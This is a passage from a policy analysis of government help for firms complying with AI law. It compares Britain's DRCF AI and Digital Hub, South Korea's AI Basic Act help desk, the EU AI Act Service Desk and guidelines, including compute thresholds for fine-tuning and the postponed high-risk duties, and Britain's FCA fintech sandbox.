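A regulator would probably get more attention than a university, so Utz and colleagues recommend that researchers work with data protection authorities. In a later campaign on cookies, the ICO (2025) tested Britain's 1,000 most used websites and found that 585 failed its checks. It wrote to the operators, opened investigations where letters did not work, and issued preliminary enforcement notices in 17 cases. When last tested, 564 of the 585 sites (96%) passed.

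The campaign had no control group, and it threatened large sites with enforcement rather than advising small firms. Still, judging by the German control group, few of these sites would have changed so soon by themselves. The ICO also persuaded companies that supply cookie banners to make their standard settings compliant, so some sites may have improved because their supplier changed those settings. Working through suppliers could also suit AI, where many small firms build on a few suppliers' models.

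A few of the AI Act's duties resemble those in the German trial. Since 2 August 2026, people must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. An authority could check this by visiting a firm's website, and the firm could often comply by adding a line of text. A notice that named the page, cited the law and supplied the wording would include most of the features that worked in Germany.

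Other duties are easy to check but uncertain in scope. Providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training data, and a program could look for one on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models and data. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than four million project descriptions there and found that very few mentioned the AI Act. Those that did mostly covered who was responsible for complying, and seldom how to comply. The study recommends automated checks and documentation templates. But some developers state that the Act does not cover their model because it is not general-purpose, and checking for a summary would not show whether they are right. Whoever sends them a notice would have to settle that legal question first.

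The hiring-software company's main duties are much less like those in the German case. An outside scan can't show whether its staff have looked for bias in the rankings, and no single change would fix a missing risk-management process. The authority could only tell the company that it needs such a process, which is closer to the Norwegian workshop than to the German letter. The company also couldn't comply by removing the feature, as a third of the compliant German owners did, because the ranking tool is its product. An authority could still check something simple, such as whether the tool is in the EU's register. The company would probably register it within days of receiving a stern letter, whether or not it had done the assessment that is supposed to come first.

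## Two AI help desks: Britain's joint service and South Korea's

The German website owners received an unsolicited diagnosis that applied to thousands of sites. A company building an AI product more often has a question about that product, and somebody has to study the product before answering. Four British regulators offered to answer such questions jointly for a year from April 2024. South Korea opened a help desk in January 2026, on the day its AI law took effect. The British service helped 20 organisations and took at least three months over each case it accepted. The Korean desk handled 552 enquiries in about ten weeks and answered most of the written ones in a day on average.

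### Who could use the British service

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) offered the AI and Digital Hub as a free pilot. The DRCF is a joint body of four regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, then called the ICO. Britain had no general AI law, so a company had to work out how each regulator's existing rules applied to its product.

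Applicants had to pass four tests, listed on the DRCF's web page for the service, *AI and Digital Hub*. The product had to be new or adapted, use AI or be largely digital, and benefit consumers or the British economy. The question also had to fall within the remits of at least two of the four regulators. The DRCF could turn down an idea that it considered well established, even if only in another market. Companies of any size could apply, and most applicants were small.

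The two-regulator test excluded simple questions and could exclude difficult ones too. The hiring-software company might well have failed it, because the ICO oversees its use of applicants' data but the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, does not belong to the DRCF. A company whose software scores loan applicants would have had a better chance of passing, because both FCA and ICO rules apply to it.

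### How the regulators drafted an answer

The DRCF's report on the pilot, *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), describes the procedure. Policy and legal specialists from all four regulators formed a project group, which checked each application and helped the applicant refine the question. One regulator then led the drafting of the reply, with contributions from the others. Every regulator involved had to approve the reply internally before the applicant received it. Directors from the four regulators met every two weeks to oversee the work.

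The DRCF wanted every member regulator to approve the advice because it covered more than one area of law and dealt with new technology. For example, if the FCA told a lender to keep detailed records of every automated decision so that it could explain refusals, the ICO might object that the lender was storing more personal data than it needed. The regulators also differed in how much risk they would accept in an informal answer, so they had to negotiate the wording. They sped this up by sharing drafts earlier, but the DRCF acknowledges that they never achieved fully cohesive answers.

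The advice gave a company no legal protection. The DRCF's conditions for participation allowed any of the regulators to change its position later or take enforcement action. The advice was not an audit, and it covered only the facts the company had described. A company could show it to its own lawyers and auditors, but needed permission to show it to anyone else, including customers, and could not suggest in public that the regulators had approved its product. These terms would not have reassured the small firms that were afraid to contact the ICO.

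### Three months or more, at £63,000 per organisation

The Hub received 30 applications in the year it ran. Nine applicants got full answers and 11 got partial help. The other ten did not meet the criteria, stopped responding or dropped out for other reasons.

The DRCF aimed to answer within eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took 93 to 169 days. The fastest answer was more than five weeks late, and the slowest took three times as long as planned. A start-up can redesign its product in that time, and the advice applied only to the product as originally described. The DRCF nevertheless described the advice as "timely" in the conclusion of its report.

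The approvals caused only part of the delay. Regulators were also still developing their policy on some points, had trouble scheduling meetings with applicants, and needed several conversations to turn some applications into questions they could answer.

| | Total | Per organisation helped (20) | Per full answer (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the Hub, April 2024 to March 2025 | £1,013,239 | £51,000 | £113,000 |
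| Running it and setting it up | £1,269,248 | £63,000 | £141,000 |

The lower row is the fairer measure of what the pilot cost, while the upper row better reflects what a second year at the same scale would have cost. The last column gives the 11 partial answers no value, which is too harsh. Most of the running cost, £803,498, went on what the DRCF calls resourcing, presumably staff time. The rest paid for marketing, videos, the website, travel and an evaluation.

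At an assumed £300 an hour, £63,000 would buy 210 hours of a private lawyer's time. But the Hub mainly offered authoritative answers about how the regulators interpreted their own rules, which a private lawyer could not have given.

The money also benefited others. The DRCF published eight anonymised case studies, and regulators learned about AI in health and finance and about working together. If 200 more companies had found the answer they needed in a case study, the cost per company helped would have been below £6,000. But the DRCF does not report how many companies used the case studies or estimate the value of what the regulators learned.

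More advertising might not have made the Hub much cheaper per case. A marketing campaign produced 3.1 million views on LinkedIn and a 197% rise in web searches for the Hub. Applications increased, particularly from smaller companies, but the total for the year was still only 30.

### Applicants who did not know what to ask

The DRCF commissioned an outside evaluation from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES), which relied on interviews, documents and feedback. Companies told CSES that they understood their duties better, felt more confident and had saved time and money. One organisation made Britain a priority market after getting the Hub's advice. Another applicant said that without the Hub it would have launched in Britain not knowing the regulatory requirements.

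That last answer is the best sign that the Hub improved compliance, but it comes from one company describing its own conduct. The DRCF does not report checking whether any of the 20 organisations followed the advice, and there was no comparison group.

CSES also found that some applicants knew too little about the rules to know what to ask, while others struggled to word questions that involved several regulators. The Hub's entry rules made this worse. A founder can't write a question about both data protection and financial regulation without already knowing that both apply, and a founder who knows that has probably had some legal help. The project group responded by publishing a sample question and answer, holding webinars and office hours, and talking to applicants earlier.

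CSES recommended keeping the Hub, expanding it modestly, and separating simple questions from complex ones. It thought combining individual advice with themed work would give the best value. In October 2025 the DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, whose first theme was agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions without a person prompting each one. By the following April the DRCF (2026) had asked for written views and held a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables. The participants it quotes include a start-up, but also Salesforce and Skyscanner, large companies with little need for a free help desk. Firms told the DRCF that small organisations and sole traders still needed clarity about data protection.

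The DRCF had intended the new model to include informal advice. But its summary of its plan for 2026/27 lists research, horizon scanning and a review of regulatory measures for AI risks, with no mention of advice to individual companies (DRCF, 2026).

### South Korea's desk

South Korea put most of its AI duties into one law, the AI Basic Act, under one ministry. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, summarises them. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label AI-generated content. High-impact AI, which resembles the EU's high-risk category, covers systems in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Companies that offer it must also manage its risks, arrange human oversight, keep records and be able to explain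 its results.

In a Startup Alliance survey from around the time the Act took effect, only 2% of start-ups were preparing a response plan. Another 48.5% did not know the law's details, and 48.5% knew of the law but were not responding adequately. The government had published its guidelines only the day before the Act took effect, according to Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*. One start-up employee had to read 420 pages of rules and guidelines and could do almost no other work.

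South Korea's help desk opened on 22 January 2026, the day the country's AI law took effect. MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026) reports that its staff included experts from the country's AI Safety Institute and the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for the Act, runs the desk with the Korea AI and Software Industry Association. Companies can phone or write in. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, the desk aims to answer written questions within 72 hours, or 14 days if they need in-depth review, and it replied within 24 hours during its first ten days.

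By 31 March the desk had taken 262 phone calls and 290 written questions. Digital Today reported that it answered 262 of the written questions in an average of one day. That average excludes the other 28, which may well have been the hardest. The total of 552 may count some companies twice, because staff told callers with difficult questions to write in.

Just over half of the written questions were about labelling. These suit a quick service because an adviser who knows the rules can apply them to most products in minutes. A chatbot's provider can usually comply with a notice or a logo on the screen, but a realistic image that users can download needs a clearer label. Under the ministry's guidelines, a company may instead use an invisible, machine-readable mark, but it must then also tell the user at least once, in text or speech.

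Small and venture firms sent about 105 of the written questions (36%), and large companies sent about 95 (33%). Since there are far more small firms than large ones, a large company was much more likely than a small one to use the desk.

On 31 March the ministry also published a casebook with 20 common questions, fuller answers on four subjects (who has duties, how to label, what counts as high-impact, and other matters) and checklists that companies can use by themselves. Companies can use the casebook to benefit from the desk's work without contacting it. The ministry had planned to run the desk until the end of 2026, but now intends to make it permanent and add legal consulting and technical advice.

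### Why the questions fell away

The desk received 132 enquiries in its first week and 44 in its ninth. The ministry attributes the drop to better understanding among companies. It may be right, but it did not test what companies understood, and enquiries would probably have fallen anyway.

The guidelines came out just before the law took effect, so many companies had the same questions at once, and those that got answers did not need to ask again. Others could get information elsewhere, such as from government briefings, which drew more than 300 people in person and about 9,000 on YouTube, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups to Continue AI Policy Briefings*. Companies that had never heard of their duties would not have called in either week.

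The law also became less urgent than it looked, because for at least a year the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies except for serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. In principle, this grace period should encourage questions, since a company that reveals a breach has little to fear for now. But it also lets busy founders put off complying.

Some start-ups were unwilling to use the desk because they would have to give the government internal information and technical material. One start-up representative told Asia Business Daily that having a support channel was completely different from sending in documents, and that the smaller the company, the harder it was to send them. The grace period does not remove this worry, because the ministry could still have the documents when the period ends, and a company may worry as much about exposing its trade secrets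 as about being fined. The reluctance probably matters most for difficult questions, which an adviser often cannot answer from a short description.

Later figures help to separate these explanations. By late September the desk had received 461 written questions, including 212 about labelling and 117 about high-impact status, according to *'Gaps in Interpretation' Across the AI Basic Act* (Cho, 2026), a report in the newspaper Electronic Times. Subtracting the March figures gives the number of questions received after March.

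| Written questions | 22 January to 31 March | April to late September |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 148 | 64 |
| High-impact status | 57 | 60 |
| Other | 85 | 47 |
| Total | 290 | 171 |
| Average per week | 30 | 7 |

The weekly number of labelling questions fell by about 84% and the number about high-impact status by about 61%, so the two became almost equally common. If companies had simply lost interest because nobody would fine them, both numbers should have fallen by similar amounts. The difference suggests that the ministry is partly right and that guidelines, briefings and the casebook probably answered many of the common labelling questions. They did less for companies that needed to know whether their product was high-impact.

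The figures don't measure whether companies now label their content correctly. The ministry has suspended most investigations, so it is not collecting that evidence, although it could check public chatbots and image generators without fining anyone.

### Questions the desk cannot settle

In November 2026, ten months after the Act took effect, the lawyer Kang Ji-won told a seminar in Seoul that companies still had trouble working out whether it covered them. Kim (2026), in *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?*, reports Kang's example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The Act applies to companies that "provide" AI, and the bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally. If that reading is right, the bank would not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and they might never know that they had something to contest. Kang said the law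 should rule out this reading, but did not say that it was correct.

Other questions concern how far the listed fields extend. Lending is on the list, but it is less clear whether that entry covers setting insurance premiums or automated share trading, or whether the entry for hiring covers other personnel decisions. As under the EU's draft guidelines, having a human make the decision does not settle whether a system is covered. If a recruiter consults applicant scores from the hiring company's software, somebody has to establish how much the scores influenced the result, and two employers may use the same software very differently.

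A help desk can offer an opinion on such cases but cannot change the Act. The Electronic Times report quotes Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, who says that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect and that binding legislation should define it.

A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can also ask the ministry for formal confirmation, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) explains in *Our Company Should Draw an 'AI Map'*. This gives difficult questions a separate process, but it needs specialists. NIA has eight people working on high-impact AI, all with other duties, according to figures a member of parliament obtained for an October 2026 hearing. *All Eight Staff in Charge of High-Impact AI Hold Other Jobs* (Choi, 2026) reports that NIA's plans put this work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, the eight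 amount to fewer than two and a half full-time staff. NIA's president told the hearing that the agency would consider adding more.

The shortage dates back to at least April 2025, when a single ministry official was drafting the Act's detailed rules with a lawyer's help, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law*.

The desk's answers may also go out of date, and a company that followed its advice in February may have to change its product again. Ahn (2026) reports in *From Managing High-Risk AI to Relaxing Content Labels* that members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would exempt simple edits such as colour correction from labelling. Another would divide the labelling duty between the developer of a model and the company that builds a service on it, and a third would add job placement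 and task allocation to the high-impact list. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *AI Basic Act Study Group Starts Drafting Provisions* that a government group also began drafting amendments in September, with reform planned for the last quarter of the year.

### Speed and depth

| | AI and Digital Hub | South Korea's desk |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 30 applications in a year | 552 enquiries in about ten weeks |
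| Target | 8 weeks | 72 hours, or 14 days for in-depth review |
| Actual time | 93 to 169 days for accepted applications | One day on average for 262 of 290 written questions |
| Typical question | How several regulators' rules apply to a new product | How to label AI content |
| Published for others | Eight case studies | A casebook with 20 common questions |

The two desks differed in the questions they handled, not just in how well they were organised. The Korean advisers dealt with one ministry's law and heard the same questions repeatedly, so the fiftieth answer on labelling took much less work than the first. The Hub chose new questions that involved at least two regulators, so it had few answers to reuse and no easy cases to bring down its average.

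Britain's service could have come closer to the Korean desk's speed by accepting simple questions and answering them separately, as CSES proposed. That would have lowered the average cost per answer but would not have sped up hard cases. The Korean desk's reported response times would be longer if they included formal confirmations of high-impact status, which require specialists the ministry lacks.

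Neither government has published a check on the accuracy of its help desk's answers. The Korean ministry could do one cheaply by having lawyers answer a random sample of old questions without seeing the desk's replies, then comparing the two sets of answers.

The damage from wrong advice depends on the question. A company that gets poor advice about a label can usually correct the wording in an afternoon. A company wrongly told that its product is not high-impact may sell it for a year without the required safeguards, and one wrongly told that its product is high-impact may spend months on work the law doesn't require. Jung Joo-yeon of Startup Alliance told Asia Business Daily that start-ups increasingly treat their technology as high-impact from the development stage, to be safe. A reliable answer could be worth a wait of several weeks to them, but a start-up with six months of cash left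 cannot wait 169 days.

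## The EU's AI Act help desk and guidelines

The EU wrote help for small firms into the AI Act. Under Article 62, national governments must train small and medium-sized enterprises in the Act's rules, answer their questions, give them priority in regulatory sandboxes and help them take part in writing technical standards. The Commission's AI Office must supply templates, run information campaigns and maintain a platform of "easy to use information" for everyone the Act covers. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the platform requirement in *Get your AI Act together*.

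Article 62 applied only from August 2026, according to *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*, a summary by another law firm, RPC. The Commission opened its help desk and platform on 8 October 2025, ten months earlier, and Germany had opened a national desk that July. Firms could therefore ask questions early, but much of the information they needed about high-risk systems did not yet exist.

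### The Commission's Service Desk

A firm can ask the AI Act Service Desk a question by creating an EU Login account and filling in an online form in any official EU language. The desk acknowledges the question and later replies by email, according to *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. BABL AI's *European Commission Launches Tender to Establish AI Act Service Desk* (2025) reports that the Commission sought an outside team to work with the AI Office on the answers. The desk's website also offers a searchable copy of the Act and a questionnaire, the Compliance Checker, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025).

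RPC noted soon after the launch that the desk's reliability and turnaround were untested. More than a year later, the Commission does not appear to have published how many questions the desk has received, how fast it answers or how many questions come from small firms. South Korea's ministry, by contrast, reported on its own desk after about ten weeks.

The desk's answers are almost certainly not legally binding. Even the Commission's formal guidelines on general-purpose AI models are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

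The desk also works with the AI Office, which is not the enforcer for many small firms. The Office supervises an AI system only if the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems. The hiring-software company rents its model from an unrelated laboratory, so it could follow the desk's advice and still face a national inspector who interprets the rule differently.

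Outsiders can at least check the answers that the desk publishes, and one of them was out of date. On 25 August 2026, its *Frequently Asked Questions* page gave the new starting dates for the high-risk duties, which legislators had just postponed. But its answer on systems already on the market still stated that the Act would cover high-risk systems sold before 2 August 2026 only if they were significantly modified. The amended law, in force since 27 July, had moved that cut-off to 2 December 2027 for tools such as hiring software. A company that first sold such a tool in October 2026 would have concluded from this answer that it had to comply in December 2027, when it would actually have to comply only after significantly changing the tool's design.

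The same answer gave 31 December 2030 as the deadline for older systems used by public authorities, but the legal deadline is 2 August 2030. The outdated cut-off could make a firm do unnecessary work, but a firm that relied on this later deadline could break the law for almost five months.

### Lawyers test the Compliance Checker

The Checker asks questions about a firm and its product, then lists the parts of the Act that probably apply. The law firm ZwillGen tried it shortly after launch, when the Commission still labelled the site a beta version. ZwillGen reports in *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) that the tool worked well for users who already understood their product in legal terms, leading them through clear steps to the exact articles that applied, with short summaries.

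The tool was much less useful to anyone unsure which of the Act's categories applied to them. It asked users whether they were a provider or a deployer, and whether they had a general-purpose AI model or an AI system, which is a finished product that may contain such a model. In ZwillGen's experience, clients need the most help with these questions. If the founder of the hiring-software company thought the firm was merely using somebody else's model, they might choose "deployer" and get a short list of duties that belong to the firm's customers.

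Another question asked whether the product was an AI system. It listed the parts of the legal definition as boxes to tick, and users who left some empty got the result that the Act did not apply. But a founder may not know how much "autonomy" a program needs to meet that part of the definition. ZwillGen found that the pop-up explanations mostly repeated the official text, although a few gave useful new examples, and that the results explained which articles applied but not how to comply with them.

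ZwillGen advised firms to treat the Checker as a starting point and consult a lawyer about high-risk tools. A law firm has an interest in giving that advice, but the faults ZwillGen describes are specific and anyone can check for them. The Commission could test the Checker by giving it to 50 founders whose products Commission lawyers had already classified and counting how many reached the right result.

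### National desks

Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, launched its AI Service Desk on 3 July 2025, mainly for businesses, especially small firms and start-ups. Its aims also include training and clearer law (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025).

According to Härting, a German law firm, the desk offers a self-assessment questionnaire, plain explanations, details of free courses and a way to ask the agency questions. The agency's answers are not binding, and it accepts no liability for how its questionnaire classifies a product. Härting considers the questionnaire suitable for clear cases but not for complex or borderline ones. ZwillGen found similar limits in the Commission's questionnaire.

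For its first year, the German desk advised on a law that the agency had no power to enforce. Germany passed the necessary legislation only on 22 July 2026 (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). The agency now also receives complaints about breaches of the Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Firms had little to fear from asking a question in 2025, but they are now writing to their supervisor. Comparing the number of enquiries before and after July 2026 would help show whether this puts firms off, but the agency does not appear to have published the figures.

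Austria's desk serves the general public as well as firms, according to RTR's *Service Desk for Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission's platform has a directory of national desks and authorities, though ZwillGen found its coverage uneven.

### A guideline that settles a question

Guidelines can answer some questions so clearly that a firm does not need to contact anyone. One such question is whether a firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new one. If it does, it must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

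The Commission answered with guidelines in July 2025, shortly before those duties began. The guidelines measure training compute in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A firm that modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's FAQ still gave this rule in April 2026.

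A standard approximation for the compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Suppose a laboratory trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for anyone modifying it is 2.4 × 10^23. The hiring-software company fine-tunes it on 100,000 CVs of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total.

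| Training | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on CVs | 50 million | 2.4 × 10^18 | 0.0003% |
| Adapting the model to a new language | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.7% |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 33% |

The company uses one hundred-thousandth of the compute that would make it a provider of the model. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second and costs €2 an hour, fine-tuning on the CVs costs about €3. Reaching the threshold would cost about €330,000, so a small firm is unlikely to do so without noticing.

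The Commission's earlier draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The language adaptation in the table would have exceeded that threshold, so a small firm doing such work would have become a provider.

Some laboratories do not publish how much compute they used, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that this makes the rule harder to apply. A small firm can often tell that its modification is below the threshold without knowing the exact figure. If the original model is above the 10^23 FLOP criterion, one-third of its compute must be more than 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so any modification that uses less than that is below the threshold.

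A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification and the new training data. The threshold is not a guarantee, because the guidelines allow case-by-case assessment. It also measures change imperfectly, since a short fine-tune can remove safety behaviour that took far more compute to train. But it gives developers a calculation they can do in minutes in place of a vague question.

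The answer covers only the duties attached to the model. The hiring-software company is still the provider of a high-risk AI system, no matter how little it fine-tunes the model. A founder who confuses a model with a system, as the Checker's users could, might draw the wrong conclusion about the company's duties even after reading the guidelines correctly.

### Late guidance and postponed duties

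The Commission had to publish guidelines on high-risk systems, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but its draft came out more than three months late. Technical standards and many of the national authorities meant to supervise firms were also late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, gives these delays as the reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

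The duties for hiring tools and other listed uses were delayed by 16 months, to December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. National governments also got until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running.

The Commission had proposed that the duties apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Firms can now plan for a known date, but the duties will start then even if the standards and tools aren't ready.

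| Help from the Commission | Due date | Time left before the hiring-tool duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 (draft published 19 May 2026) | 18 months from the draft |
| Guidance and template for monitoring a product after sale | 2 September 2027 | 3 months |
| Simplified form for technical documentation | None | Unknown |
| Guidelines on simplified quality management | None | Unknown |

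Only the last two items are meant specifically for smaller firms. A firm that chooses simplified documentation must use the Commission's form, so it cannot choose that option until the form exists. The regulation's preamble calls for the Commission's support measures to be ready "in due time" but sets no date for either item.

### Who gains from the delay

The delay should help small firms more than large ones, because small firms depend more on standards and official templates. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret a general duty to manage risk, but a 15-person company that does the same may have to redo the work when the standard appears. The extra 16 months let it wait for the standard and do the work once. ACT, the trade association that had lobbied for the changes, welcomed them.

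Consumer groups doubted that small firms would benefit most. In *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Armangau quotes the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who called the proposal deregulation almost exclusively for the benefit of large technology companies. Finance Watch, a campaign group, warned that biased models could deny people loans without their knowledge. A comparison between small and large firms leaves out the risks that the delay poses to people who apply for jobs and loans.

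The delay also gives firms that prepared on time a reason to complain. The Act exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amended text clarifies that selling one copy is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. Legislators moved the starting date back by 16 months, which extended the exemption to systems first sold during that time.

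Suppose two companies sell similar hiring tools, and compliance costs each €50,000. Company A did the work by August 2026, as the original law required. Company B skips it and sells its first copy in November 2027. Company B may keep selling that version to private employers without ever doing the work, so it can charge less than Company A. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply because its first sale came after August 2026.

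Company B's advantage may not last. Software changes often, and a change to the underlying model could count as a significant change of design. Large customers may demand the paperwork anyway. The exemption also gives Company B a reason to leave a known bias in its rankings, if correcting it would require a redesign that made the whole Act apply.

Company A does get one benefit from starting early. Testing for racial bias may require data about applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. Even before the high-risk duties begin, the amended Act lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias, if other data would not work and they follow strict safeguards.

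The unfairness to firms that complied early comes mostly from the exemption. Legislators could have postponed the duties for everyone while keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for exempt systems. Small firms would have had the same extra time, and nobody would have gained a lasting advantage by waiting.

### New rules for small and mid-sized firms

The amendments also widened several concessions. Previously, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could use simplified quality management, but the hiring-software company, with its staff of 15, can now qualify. Small mid-caps gained some of the benefits that SMEs already had.

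| Concession | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes, as before | Yes, new |
| Simplified quality management | Yes, extended from microenterprises | No |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes, as before | Yes, new, but not for prohibited practices |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox, if the AI Office sets one up | Yes, new | Yes, new |
| Training, advice and sandbox priority under Article 62 | Yes, unchanged | No |

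Another change reduced the duty to train staff in AI. The duty had been vague, which cost some firms money. Providers and deployers must now take steps to help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

Small firms may gain more from a change to the rules on fines. A model's supplier and the firm that builds on the model must agree in writing what help the supplier will give, and they can now be fined if they don't. The small firm could be fined too, but the risk of a fine gives it a stronger argument when it asks a much larger supplier for documents.

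Providers of general-purpose models already have to give documentation to the firms that build on them. The AI Office has opened a channel for those firms to report model providers that break the rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). For a small firm that lacks information, the channel could be more useful than a help desk, if the firm can risk a dispute with its supplier.

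### Staff and national authorities

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply to a member of parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It previously had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In July 2026 it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

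Most of that monitoring concerns large model developers rather than small firms. Three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office may have too few staff even for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

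The German federal government's bill to implement the Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), lists the specialist posts that the government estimates several agencies need.

| German federal agency | Specialist posts required |
|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency (main AI supervisor) | 33.2 |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 |
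| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 |
| Total | 59.2 |

The Federal Network Agency also needs 9.8 support posts. These figures are estimates, and later budgets decide how many posts the agencies get. The German total happens to match the number of experts, 59, who could answer one question a year from every company in the Commission's rough EU-wide count. But the German staff must also handle inspections, complaints and a sandbox, so they can spend only part of their time on advice. Comparable figures for other member states do not seem to be public.

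It is also unclear how many member states had named their authorities by late 2026. Many missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. FoxxeLabs' *Ireland's August 2026 AI Office Deadline*, an unsigned web page, says that only eight of the 27 had named theirs by April 2026, but gives little support for the number. Germany's law came almost a year late. When Chancellor Friedrich Merz sent the bill to the upper house in February, he asked for urgent treatment, partly because companies could not meet their obligations without knowing which authority was responsible.

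## Britain's financial technology sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has run a sandbox for financial technology (fintech) since 2016, while EU governments have until August 2027 to set up an AI sandbox. The FCA's was the world's first regulatory sandbox, and more than 50 countries have since set up their own. One team of economists found that firms raised more money after they entered the FCA's sandbox, while another found no clear gain. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether these firms went on to break fewer rules or harm fewer customers.

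### How a test works

The sandbox does not exempt firms from regulation. A firm that wants to lend money, sell insurance or carry out another regulated activity still needs the FCA's authorisation, a form of licence. According to the FCA's web page *Regulatory Sandbox*, a firm in the sandbox gets a restricted authorisation that covers only the agreed test.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets five tests for applicants. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new, benefit consumers and be ready to try out, and the firm must need the FCA's support. Until 2021 the FCA admitted firms in cohorts, but firms can now apply at any time.

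Each firm gets a case officer, who helps design the test and explains how the rules apply. The FCA can give an informal steer, which the firm follows at its own risk, or more formal guidance about the test. It can waive its own rules but not national law. If neither guidance nor a waiver is suitable, it can issue a no-action letter that lasts only as long as the test.

The customers are real, so the FCA limits their number and adds safeguards for each test. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a firm that promised to sell people's homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value interest-free. The FCA made it hold extra capital so it could afford those loans. Another firm sent customers automated financial advice but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed it was suitable, which gave a qualified adviser time to check it. Every firm also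 needs a plan for ending its test early with as little harm to customers as possible.

The FCA cannot remove every obstacle. Nine of the first 50 firms it accepted never ran a test, in some cases because they could not agree terms with a partner. Banks refused accounts to several others.

### More applicants, but few places

By March 2026 the FCA had received at least 823 applications and accepted at least 202, or about a quarter. These totals are sums of figures in *Freedom of Information* (2026), the FCA's reply to a data request. The reply does not show January to March 2024 separately.

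| Period | Applications | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the last cohort, to December 2023 | 128 | 6 | 5% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The 5% rate is probably too low, because the FCA calculated some of those figures from published totals that count a firm only after its test begins. The latest fall looks more real, since applications nearly tripled in a year while the number of firms accepted fell by two. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, the most common reasons for refusal were that the applicant did not need the support (59%) and that its idea was not genuinely new (58%). The FCA also gives priority to firms that can apply for authorisation within three months.

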